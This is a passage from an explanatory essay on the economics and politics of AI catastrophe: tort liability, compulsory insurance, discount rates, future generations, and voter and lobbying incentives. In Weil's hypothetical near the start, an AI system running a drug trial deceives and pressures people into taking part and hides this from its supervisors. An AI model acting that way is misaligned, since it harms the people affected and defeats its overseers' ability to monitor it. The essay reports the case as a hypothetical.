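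These disputes mostly concern businesses that use AI, and the sums are small compared with the cost of a catastrophe. The reinsurer Munich Re offers developers up to $50 million of cover for AI errors. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Their interest is consistent with Shavell, because a company with large assets has reason to insure them against a loss it would have to bear, but no such reason to insure the next $9 trillion.

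### Making companies pay for near misses

Nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, so Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, courts would add punitive damages, a payment on top of the victims' compensation, for the catastrophe the company risked.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system running a trial of a dangerous drug. It cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe with an average cost of $1 trillion. The expected loss was $2 billion, which is divided among the hundred participants, so each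 receives another $20 million.

American law makes such an award very difficult. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks victims could seldom prove either in AI cases. The punitive damages here would also be 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, partly because companies could then know what to expect before the first accident.

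A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Weil replies that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury would at least have seen how one system failed. That is fair, but a jury that overestimated the risk could bankrupt a company, whereas an official who did so might require an unnecessary test.

The proposal also depends on how often dangerous systems cause smaller harms that lead to successful lawsuits. The $2 billion award gives the company the right incentive only if every such deployment leads to one. If only one in ten does, the award has to be $20 billion. If one in a thousand does, it has to be $2 trillion, and the company is judgment-proof again. Weil accepts that his proposal would not work well if catastrophes came without smaller failures first.

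A reader of Weil's summary worried that companies might learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil agreed that this was a danger. He would award punitive damages only where the best ways to prevent the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

Liability has other problems that larger damages awards would not solve. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) warns that developers could move to countries with weaker rules, that governments are often immune from lawsuits, and that there would still be too little safety research because anyone can use the results.

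### Requiring companies to insure

Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company could not release a new model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to cover the risk itself. The requirement would add a more cautious decision-maker and make the company pay for the risk before anything went wrong.

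Compulsory insurance can also make a company less careful. Shavell describes a utility with $200 million of assets that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can check the plant's safety equipment and lower the premium for it, the utility will install the right amount of it. But if the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility saves nothing by training them better. Without insurance, it would have some reason to train them well, because an accident could cost it its own $200 million.

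Regulators could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets, but this would keep out some companies that ought to operate. For example, a chemical plant might have an expected accident cost of $100,000 and a worst case of several million dollars. An owner willing to pay the $100,000 might not have enough assets to cover the worst case.

Trout concludes that compulsory insurance could make frontier AI safer, but only if the government designs it carefully. If many businesses had to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could. The largest AI companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries called captives, which would have little reason to challenge their owners.

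Trout prefers an insurance requirement that applies only to the few leading developers and only to named catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and cover from a captive, an insurer that serves only its owner, would not count. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that most would refuse to offer much more than $500 million. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they failed to agree, the government would make insurance companies provide the cover jointly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also favours a mutual. It also considers catastrophe bonds, which lose investors their money if a disaster happens, but finds that AI companies know far more about the risk than the investors would.

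A single specialised insurer could employ engineers, inspect laboratories and pay for research that helps all its members. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could price one AI company's risk accurately, because cyber insurers have struggled to price their own customers' risks. Trout replies that an insurer can still insist on particular precautions, just as cyber insurers require customers to use more than a password. His case rests on economic theory and comparisons with other industries, and he does not estimate how much harm the insurance requirement would prevent.

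A $2 billion policy would also give the insurer little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. In the example, the insurer would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying $2 billion, an expected cost of $2 million, so it would have no more reason than the company to pay for the $5 billion measure. Trout accepts that commercial insurers cannot cover existential risk, but hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also reduce it. They might do so if both kinds of disaster have the same causes.

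### The nuclear precedent

In the early years of nuclear power, American utilities were reluctant to build plants because they could not get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy insurance, limited their liability and promised government money for losses beyond the insurance. Each large plant now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors share the excess until the total reaches roughly $16 billion, the legal limit on liability. By comparison, the Japanese government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion.

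The act did create the kind of insurer that Trout wants for AI. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for the riskier ones. But its maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, is not much higher than in 1957, so insurers have not taken on a much larger share of the worst case despite more than sixty years of experience.

Weil thinks the act is a poor model for AI. He argues that limiting a nuclear operator's liability does little harm because regulators know how to make a plant safe. Nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system safe, and he argues that limiting developers' liability would remove their financial reason to find out. Fear of uninsured losses held utilities back until the government took on some of the risk, which supports part of his argument. Leading AI companies have gone ahead without that protection,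 but some industry officials have already called for a government backstop.

Trout has proposed that the government provide a backstop by charging AI companies to cover the losses that private insurers won't. In the example, it would charge $9 billion for the loss above the company's own $1 trillion. If the government waived the charge for a company that removed the risk, the $5 billion measure would save the company $10 billion, made up of the $9 billion charge and $1 billion in expected losses of its own. Even a company that cared only about money would then buy the measure. The government would first need to know that the risk was 1 in 1,000 and that the measure worked.

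## Why do future generations count for so little in today's decisions?

A government that charged AI companies for the risk of a disaster would have to put a value on the losses, including those of people not yet born. Economists usually discount later losses, which can shrink them almost to nothing. Future people also have no votes, money or lawyers to object with. Either problem could lead a society to spend too little on preventing a catastrophe, but both matter less if the catastrophe would happen soon.

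### Where the discount rate comes from

To compare future costs and benefits with present ones, economists usually reduce the future ones by a percentage, called the discount rate, for each year of delay. The most common way to choose the rate comes from a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, by the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey.

Suppose a society gives up £1 today in return for a payment in t years. If the money grows at a rate of r a year, the payment will be (1 + r)^t pounds. Each of those pounds may be worth less than a pound today for two reasons. One is pure time preference, ρ, which means caring less about people's wellbeing simply because it comes later. This divides the value of each pound by (1 + ρ)^t. The other is growth. If consumption per person grows by g a year, people will consume (1 + g)^t times as much, and an extra pound does less for someone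 who is richer. If its value is proportional to C^(−θ), as in Weitzman's theorem, growth multiplies it by (1 + g)^(−θt). The society breaks even when

(1 + r)^t · (1 + g)^(−θt) / (1 + ρ)^t = 1

Taking the t-th root gives 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ. For small percentages, this is very close to the Ramsey formula:

r = ρ + θg

If growth is 2 per cent a year, people will be twice as rich in 35 years. An extra pound will then be worth half as much as it is today if θ is 1, and a quarter as much if θ is 2.

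Small differences in the rate have enormous effects over a century:

| Discount rate | Share of its value that a loss in 100 years keeps | Value today of a $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/2.7 | $370 billion |
| 3% | 1/19 | $52 billion |
| 7% | 1/868 | $1.2 billion |

The growth part of the formula is not unfair to future people. It gives a poor generation a reason not to make sacrifices for a rich one, but it assumes that later generations will be richer, which may not be true of the survivors of a catastrophe. Pure time preference is harder to defend, since it gives a person's suffering less weight merely because it happens later.

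### Stern and Nordhaus

The Stern Review used a pure time preference of 0.1 per cent, solely to allow for the chance of extinction. With a θ of 1 and growth of 1.3 per cent, its discount rate was 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus objected in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007). His climate model used a pure time preference of 1.5 per cent and a θ of 2, which give a discount rate of 5.5 per cent if growth is 2 per cent. A $1 trillion loss in 100 years is worth about $250 billion today at Stern's rate and less than $5 billion at Nordhaus's. When Nordhaus put Stern's discounting into his model, the best carbon tax rose about tenfold.

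Nordhaus imagined a flaw in the climate that would lower the world's consumption by 0.1 per cent, starting in 2200 and continuing forever. On Stern's assumptions, people in 2007 should have been willing to give up 56 per cent of a year's consumption to remove it, because the small losses would add up over thousands of years. With a pure time preference of 1.5 per cent and everything else unchanged, the figure would be about 0.4 per cent.

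The economist Partha Dasgupta objected instead that Stern's θ was too low. In a simple economy where investments earn 4 per cent, Stern's values would require people to save 97.5 per cent of their income. With a θ of 2, they would save about half. Stern replied that the simple model leaves out technical progress, which makes later generations richer even if the present one saves much less.

Nordhaus thought the discount rate should match what people earn on their investments. If a climate project returns 2 per cent and other investments return 5.5 per cent, the present generation could leave its descendants better off by investing elsewhere. Stern replied that market returns reflect how living people plan their own lives, and that the unborn take no part in those markets. Nordhaus's argument is reasonable for damage that money can repair, but much weaker for extinction, because nobody would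 be left to inherit the investments.

Economists have since moved closer to Stern. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Moritz Drupp and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on discounting. The median recommended discount rate was 2 per cent, which more than three-quarters of the experts found acceptable. Their most common value for pure time preference was zero, though the median was 0.5 per cent.

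### Should a life count for less because it comes later?

Ramsey called discounting later wellbeing "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen ask readers to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh points out that at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the life of Christopher Columbus would be worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today.

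Cowen and Parfit argue that the passage of time is not itself a reason to give an event less weight, though there are often other good reasons to give a later event less weight. A distant harm may be less certain, or its victims may be richer. An analyst can account for these differences directly by lowering the harm's probability or the value placed on lost money. A fixed yearly discount rate is a poor substitute because it would give less weight to a death from nuclear waste in 300 years even if engineers were sure that the container would leak.

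A serious argument for discounting future lives comes from Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin, who showed in 1983 that discounting money but not lives can make it seem best to postpone every health programme forever. If $1 million saves one life today, investing it at 3 per cent for a century produces $19 million, enough to save 19 lives if the cost of saving a life doesn't change. Waiting another century would be better still. Discounting lives at the same rate as money removes this paradox. But the argument assumes that the same opportunity will still exist later, and invested money can't protect anyone from a catastrophe that happens before it is spent.

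The economist Kenneth Arrow defended a modest time preference because he thought a generation may give some priority to its own interests, as parents do to their own children. Many people would agree, but this doesn't justify discounting at a fixed yearly rate. Most people feel closer to their grandchildren than to strangers 300 years from now, but few would say that strangers in 600 years matter thousands of times less than strangers in 300, as a rate of 3 per cent implies.

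### The rates governments use

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026), the British government's guidance, set a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, made up of 0.5 per cent for pure time preference, 2 per cent for growth and 1 per cent for the risk of catastrophe and other general risks. It set a rate of 1.5 per cent for lives and health, because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as people get richer. Officials also had to repeat the calculation without pure time preference for any project lasting more than 50 years, a rule based on Stern's view.

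An allowance for catastrophe makes sense for an ordinary project such as a bridge, which would be of little use if society collapsed, but not for a project meant to prevent the collapse. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent study for the Treasury, found that the 1 per cent allowance mixed existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts. It recommended a discount rate of 3 per cent for most projects but only 1.5 per cent for those that protect society from severe disasters, such as preparing for pandemics. These projects do the most good when people are poorest, so each pound of benefit is worth more.

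Both rates would fall for benefits more than 30 years away, because long-term growth is uncertain. Under the February guidance, a benefit of £1 billion in 100 years was worth about £51 million. On Freeman and Groom's schedule, it would be worth £78 million for an ordinary project and £339 million for one that protects against disasters. AI safety would fit their description, though it is not among their examples. The government then lowered its main rate to 3 per cent and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part (University of York, 2026).

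American policy has instead moved towards higher discount rates. In 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set a standard rate of 2 per cent for analysing regulations, at which a loss in 100 years keeps about a seventh of its value. It rescinded this guidance in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, after a White House order to bring back the 2003 version. Agencies must therefore use both 3 and 7 per cent again. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also restored the 1992 guidance on federal spending programmes, which recommends 7 per cent.

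OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* gives the example of a regulation that costs $200 million a year forever. At a 7 per cent discount rate, those costs have a present value of $2.9 billion, and about 97 per cent of that comes from the first 50 years. At 1 per cent, the first 50 years would account for only 39 per cent.

### Do people who may never exist have a claim on us?

Discounting is about how much future people's wellbeing should count, assuming they will exist. Extinction raises a further question, because it would prevent them from existing.

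On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, added up over everyone who ever lives, so a new happy life is a gain, just as an improvement to an existing life is. Extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths it caused. If 10^16 people might otherwise live, as Bostrom estimated, the lost future lives would outnumber the 8 billion dead by more than a million to one. This conclusion assumes that those lives would be good on average. If most would be miserable, the total view implies that their absence is a benefit.

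On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction would still be terrible on these views because it would kill everyone alive, but people who never exist lose nothing. Expecting extinction could also harm the living. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people do depends on others coming after them. A scientist working on a cancer treatment that will take 50 years to develop would see little point in the work if humanity were about to end.

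Parfit found a strong objection to each. The total view leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, which hardly anyone believes. Suppose 10 billion people each have a wellbeing of 100, for a total of 1 trillion. On the total view, a world of 2 trillion people with lives barely worth living, each with a wellbeing of 1, would be better because its total is 2 trillion.

Person-affecting views face the non-identity problem. Suppose a country chooses between conserving its resources and using them up, which would make life much harder in 200 years. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after 200 years the two policies would have produced entirely different people. If the country uses up its resources, the people who live with the result would not have been better off under conservation, because they would never have been born. As long as their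 lives are worth living, the policy is worse for none of them, yet most people think it is wrong.

Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value, and notes that people talk about being good ancestors and leaving a better world. These attitudes show that people care about whoever comes next, but not that a world with 20 billion happy people is twice as good as one with 10 billion. A government can justify some spending on AI safety without settling whether additional lives have value, because both views count the deaths of everyone now alive.

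### Who speaks for the unborn?

A government that wanted to protect future people would still face pressure from voters who live now. But present voters may be less selfish than this suggests. In *Cooperating with the Future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014), groups of five shared a pool of 100 units. If a group took no more than 50, the next group received a full pool. If it took more, later groups got nothing. When each player decided separately, most took a sustainable share, but a greedy minority nearly always exhausted the pool. When the group voted and everyone received the median amount, the pool usually survived. Voting failed if it did not bind every player, which is a problem for AI because voters in one country cannot bind companies in another.

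Several countries have created offices to represent future people. A Welsh law of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and established a Future Generations Commissioner to advise them. Public bodies must respond to the commissioner's recommendations but can reject them if they give reasons. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, and the Welsh first minister cancelled it in 2019. He cited the cost and the environmental damage, so it is hard to know how much difference she made. The Auditor General for Wales reported in 2025 that the law had influenced public bodies but had not produced the wider change intended.

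Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its 17 members respond to a government report on long-term issues once each parliamentary term and commission their own studies, but they rarely handle legislation. The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio found that members valued the committee as a place for discussion across party lines, but that its direct influence on policy was limited.

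Hungary gave its ombudsman for future generations more power. Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer who took the post in 2008, could investigate complaints, take part in court cases and try to stop harmful projects. He opposed a military radar station near the city of Pécs and a straw-burning power plant near the Tokaj vineyards. In 2012, under a new constitution, the government reduced the post to a deputy ombudsman with weaker powers. Israel's commissioner for future generations could examine bills and ask for time to study them, but parliament let the commission lapse in 2006 after a single term. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the two offices that could most easily obstruct a government were weakened or allowed to lapse, while the two that mainly give advice have survived.

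The United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. Governments promised to take account of the needs of people who do not yet exist, but the declaration is not binding, and governments will not fully review it until the UN session that begins in 2028.

These institutions have done little about AI catastrophes. The Finnish committee published a study of 100 emerging technologies, many of them based on AI, and questioned a language model at a hearing in 2021. But this work mainly concerned how technology might change society. The UN's members dealt with AI in a separate agreement, the Global Digital Compact, which led to an international scientific panel on AI. None of the offices for future generations can inspect an AI laboratory or delay a release.

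### Should they have more power?

A representative of future generations could have more influence with a vote in parliament or a veto over certain laws. One objection is that nobody could hold such a representative to account, because future people, unlike today's voters, cannot express their wishes or remove someone who ignores them. The representative might use their name to promote personal opinions.

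Representatives of future generations could disagree about AI. One might demand a ten-year pause to reduce the risk of extinction, while another might want faster progress so that children born in 2040 could benefit from new medicines. Both could sincerely claim to speak for future people, and an election among the living would be a fairer way to choose between them than letting either one decide.

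Supporters can point out that democracies already give power to unelected judges and central bankers, but judges apply laws that parliaments can change, and people can usually judge a central bank against a target, such as 2 per cent inflation. There is no similar measure for the interests of people in 2150. The political scientist Graham Smith has argued that offices for future generations need more public participation to be legitimate, such as citizens' assemblies, where randomly selected people hear evidence and make recommendations. An assembly on AI risk would at least give its members time to think about the future, while leaving the final decision to elected politicians.

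### Does longtermism ask for too much?

Shulman and Thornley argue that concern for future generations is a poor basis for government policy because it would require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, far beyond what voters would accept. On the total view, with 10^16 possible future lives valued at $10 million each, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth $100 trillion, nearly as much as the world produces in a year.

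For example, they say it could pay researchers high salaries to stop working on technologies with even a very small chance of causing extinction. It could also build underground colonies whose residents would stay cut off from the world, ready to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and no democratic government could keep such a policy for long.

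Shulman and Thornley would therefore have governments rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already supports much more spending for the sake of living people. They also argue that this would lower existential risk by almost as much as a policy based on longtermism, because the best measures would pass a cost-benefit test anyway and each further measure would achieve less. Suppose an engineered virus has a 10 per cent chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, so the overall risk is 1 per cent. Halving either chance lowers the risk by half a percentage point. Halving the other chance as well lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

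Voters could still pay for some things that mainly help future people, such as refuges. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, the government would have $1.65 billion a year to spend on them. Longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should not ask the government to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

Longtermists can find a reply in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Its argument about what people ought to do applies when the stakes for the future are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and nobody's rights are violated, so it supports spending more on AI safety but not abolishing pensions. Voters may also accept more than Shulman and Thornley expect, since the median American in Coleman and colleagues' survey thought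 that 11 per cent of global income should go to preventing extinction. But people may be less willing to pay the tax than their survey answers suggest.

A longtermist could also object to the word "almost". If cost-benefit analysis left the risk of extinction 0.1 percentage points higher than a longtermist policy would, the difference would be 10 trillion lives on average. The total view gives no reason to treat that as small, so a longtermist who accepts the compromise must do so out of respect for voters or because nothing better is politically possible.

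The huge numbers themselves are open to doubt because, as David Thorstad pointed out in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), they depend on the risk falling later. Suppose humanity has a 1-in-6 chance of extinction in every century, the figure Ord gives for this one. It would then survive for an average of five more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would raise the average to six. The gain is one extra century of human life, perhaps 10 or 15 billion people, which is much closer to the number alive today than to 10^16. Longtermists usually reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that humanity will be much safer if it survives this period. If they are right, the future could be very long, but they need evidence that later technologies will not be just as dangerous.

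### What if the catastrophe comes within our lifetimes?

Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2042, when most people alive today would still be alive. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a disaster in that year would count for about 62 per cent as much as one today, and at 7 per cent for about a third as much. The higher rate makes a large difference, but experts' estimates of the probability of disaster differ by far more than a factor of three.

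Ignoring future generations also makes little difference to the case for a larger safety budget, since about 80 per cent of the benefit in Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis goes to Americans who are already alive. If governments spend less than such an analysis justifies, they are neglecting living people too, and may be doing so for other reasons, such as the way voters treat disaster prevention.

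Climate funding is further evidence that indifference to future people is not the main reason AI risks are neglected. Much of the damage from today's emissions will fall on people born later, yet climate policy receives far more money than AI safety. Indifference to the future would leave both underfunded, but it can't explain why AI safety gets so much less.

Counting future people matters more when a catastrophe would have lasting effects. If a regime used AI to gain permanent control of the world, someone who is 40 today might live under it for 45 years, and every generation after her would live under it too. A cost-benefit analysis that counted only people alive today would leave out nearly all of that harm.

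How fast companies should develop AI also depends heavily on whether future generations count. Jones found that a living person who hopes AI will double her remaining years might accept a considerable risk of extinction, because she could die before a safer system arrived. Someone born in 2150 would lose very little if people in the 2020s waited ten years. Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, on the total view, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. An elderly patient who needs a new drug would disagree, and unlike people not yet born, she can vote.

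## Why do governments prepare too little for disasters that have not happened?

Living voters have their own reasons to want protection from disasters, but the politicians they elect often fail to provide it. The usual explanation is that prevention costs money now and wins politicians almost no credit later. A mayor who spends $20 million on a flood wall may do worse at the next election than one who builds nothing and hands out blankets and cheques after the flood.

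### Votes for relief, but not for preparation

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) is the best-known test of this explanation. It covers the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties, using records of disaster damage and federal spending in each. It distinguishes relief, which is money paid after a disaster, for example to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, which is money spent beforehand, for example on flood defences or planning for earthquakes.

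Some counties always vote for the same party, and some have far more floods than others. Healy and Malhotra therefore looked at how votes changed within each county as spending changed. In simplified form, their equation was

V = a + b·ln(damage + 1) + c·ln(relief + 1) + d·ln(preparedness + 1) + e·(previous V)

Here V is the percentage of the vote that went to the president's party, and a varies by county and by election. Damage and spending are in dollars per person over the three years before the election.

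The estimate for c, the coefficient on relief spending, was about 0.45. If relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party therefore gained 0.45 × ln(11/2), or about 0.8 percentage points, which is one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimate for d, the coefficient on preparedness spending, was slightly below zero, but the difference from zero could easily have been chance. On average, voters did not reward the president's party for preparing.

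Federal spending matched these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. Counties that had supported the president's party in the previous election received more relief than others, but no more preparedness money.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, lowered damage in the next election cycle by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49 million, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. The benefit continues in later cycles, though it shrinks as flood walls wear out. Assuming 6 per cent wear a year and a 4 per cent interest rate, they put the total saving at about $15 per dollar. At that rate, spending another $1 per American on preparedness, $291 million in all, would have left the country about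 $4 billion better off.

The $15 is an average, and the next dollar would probably achieve less if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects. It is also imprecise, since the statistical error in the 0.105 alone gives a range from about $3 to $27, but even $3 would be a good return. The US Chamber of Commerce puts the saving at $13 per dollar, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026).

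Why voters ignored preparedness is less clear. Confusion about which president deserved the credit is a poor explanation, because voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term. The idea that voters remember only the last few months is also doubtful, because relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years. Who received the money mattered more. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief for whole communities, such as money for clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward a grant to strengthen their own roof.

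If voters treat AI safety like disaster preparation, it would win governments few votes, because no household receives a cheque from it. But voters might respond differently to AI because it is a new danger, while floods and storms are familiar.

### Do voters oppose prevention, or just not hear about it?

Election results can't show what people want, because a voter may strongly favour flood defences and never learn that the government paid for some near her home.

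For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. They found that 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent would do the opposite. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Prevention remained more popular than relief after people read arguments for both, and respondents said they would reward a governor more for prevention than for relief.

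Such answers don't commit respondents to anything, and the survey explained what prevention was, which an election campaign may never do. But Gilens and colleagues also looked at ballot measures on disaster prevention, where voters decided actual policies, and found that they passed as often as measures on other subjects. They suggest that voters hear little about prevention but do hear about relief, because it follows a disaster that is already in the news.

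Both studies could be right. Voters may want prevention and still give nobody credit for it, and a politician who looks only at past elections would conclude that voters don't care about it. Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that state legislators make this mistake and think their constituents are more interested in relief than in prevention. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports a survey experiment with legislators and the public, which found that the public was equally interested in both.

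A US federal programme called Project Impact provides weak evidence that publicity could lead voters to reward disaster preparation. In the late 1990s, the disaster agency FEMA gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 percentage points more favourable to them in these counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme had reportedly helped to limit the earthquake's damage.

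### Will people pay now for a benefit later?

Voters might know about a programme and want what it promises, yet doubt that the government will deliver it. In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, Jacobs and Matthews (2013) describe an experiment on Social Security, the US public pension system. They told Americans that the system would run short of money and proposed modest tax rises and benefit cuts now to avoid much larger ones later. Support was nearly 20 per cent higher among participants who read that the shortage was 5 years away than among those who read that it was 40 years away.

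Jacobs and Matthews found that delaying a benefit made people less willing to pay for it only if they had little trust in government. People who trusted the government were about as willing to pay for a benefit in 40 years as for one in 5. The delay also had less effect when participants read that the reform would be easy to carry out. Jacobs and Matthews found little evidence that impatience was the cause. Over 40 years, a plan has more time to go wrong, and a later government has more chances to spend the money on something else.

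In follow-up studies, people were more willing to pay higher taxes if the law reserved the money for a stated purpose. They also preferred that their local government, rather than Congress, oversee new infrastructure. *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017) develops these findings into a general theory that people support public investment when institutions make the promised benefits credible.

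Not all the evidence supports Jacobs and Matthews. *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?* (2021) describes an experiment in which people chose between policies that differed in several ways, including when the benefits would arrive. Participants were only slightly impatient, as Jacobs and Matthews would expect, but their trust in politicians did not affect how much the delay mattered to them. More educated participants were more willing to choose distant benefits.

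Trust is probably a larger obstacle for AI than for pensions, because citizens can check whether their pensions arrive but not whether a safety institute has lowered the chance of a catastrophe. Even people who accept that the danger is serious may doubt that officials understand the models, or suspect that the companies will write the rules. In a laboratory experiment described in UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, voters lost trust in leaders who could profit personally from the policies they supported.

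### Olson and the advantage of small groups

Even a policy that most people want can lose to a small group that opposes it. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each and be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. Its total benefit would be $3 billion, against a total cost of $1 billion. Each company could sensibly spend millions of dollars to stop the rule. A citizen would have little reason to spend even an afternoon reading it, because she would gain only $10, her effort would almost certainly not change the result, and she would benefit from the rule even if she did nothing.

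In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh applies the same reasoning to extinction risk, where mitigation has immediate, concentrated costs and delayed, diffuse benefits. Olson allowed for an exception when one member of a large group gains enough from a public good that it may pay for the good alone, and everyone else benefits for free.

Both the AI industry and its critics spent money on the US elections of November 2026 to influence AI policy. Much of it went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the spending and results of the two largest AI networks. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) identifies their main donors.

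| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Main donors | Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave about half |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
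| New York primary in June | $8 million against Alex Bores, who lost | $15 million for Bores |

*Sources: NDTV Profit and Scripps News.*

Opponents of regulation spent somewhat less than its supporters, although on a simple reading of Olson they should have spent far more. Anthropic's role helps to explain this, because a large company can pay for a campaign that millions of citizens would not organise themselves. Anthropic may also have commercial reasons to want rules that bind its rivals. The money on both sides came largely from the technology industry, so the spending does not show that the public had overcome Olson's problem.

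The win rates are a poor measure of which side had more influence. Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. In the Bores race, which both sides treated as a major test, the side that spent less won. Bores had written New York's AI safety law, and his defeat could have frightened other politicians away from the subject. But it also mobilised supporters of regulation, and Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

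Later races went worse for the industry. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican who lost a Senate race in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First, which supports regulation, also backed several Republicans who lost.

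Both networks mostly stayed out of close races in November. An analysis by The Intercept found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending on contested general-election races (cited in HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). The Intercept attributed this to AI's unpopularity, but Leading the Future said that money achieves more in primaries because fewer voters know the candidates.

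Donations also won less agreement than the donors may have wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, but he backed state AI rules that its funders opposed. However, an industry needs fewer allies to block a law than a campaign needs to pass one. A federal bill needs a majority in the House, usually the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature, so opponents can stop it at any of these three stages. Spending $50 million to oppose a law that would cost a company $1 billion pays off if it lowers the law's chance of passing by more than five percentage points.

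Voters did organise successfully against data centres, the buildings that house AI companies' chips. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict them. Olson's theory explains this quite well, because residents near a data centre may face noise and higher electricity bills, and can discuss these problems with neighbours who share them. An AI catastrophe would threaten the same residents far more seriously, but no town has a special reason to act first.

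### How a disaster changes what governments do

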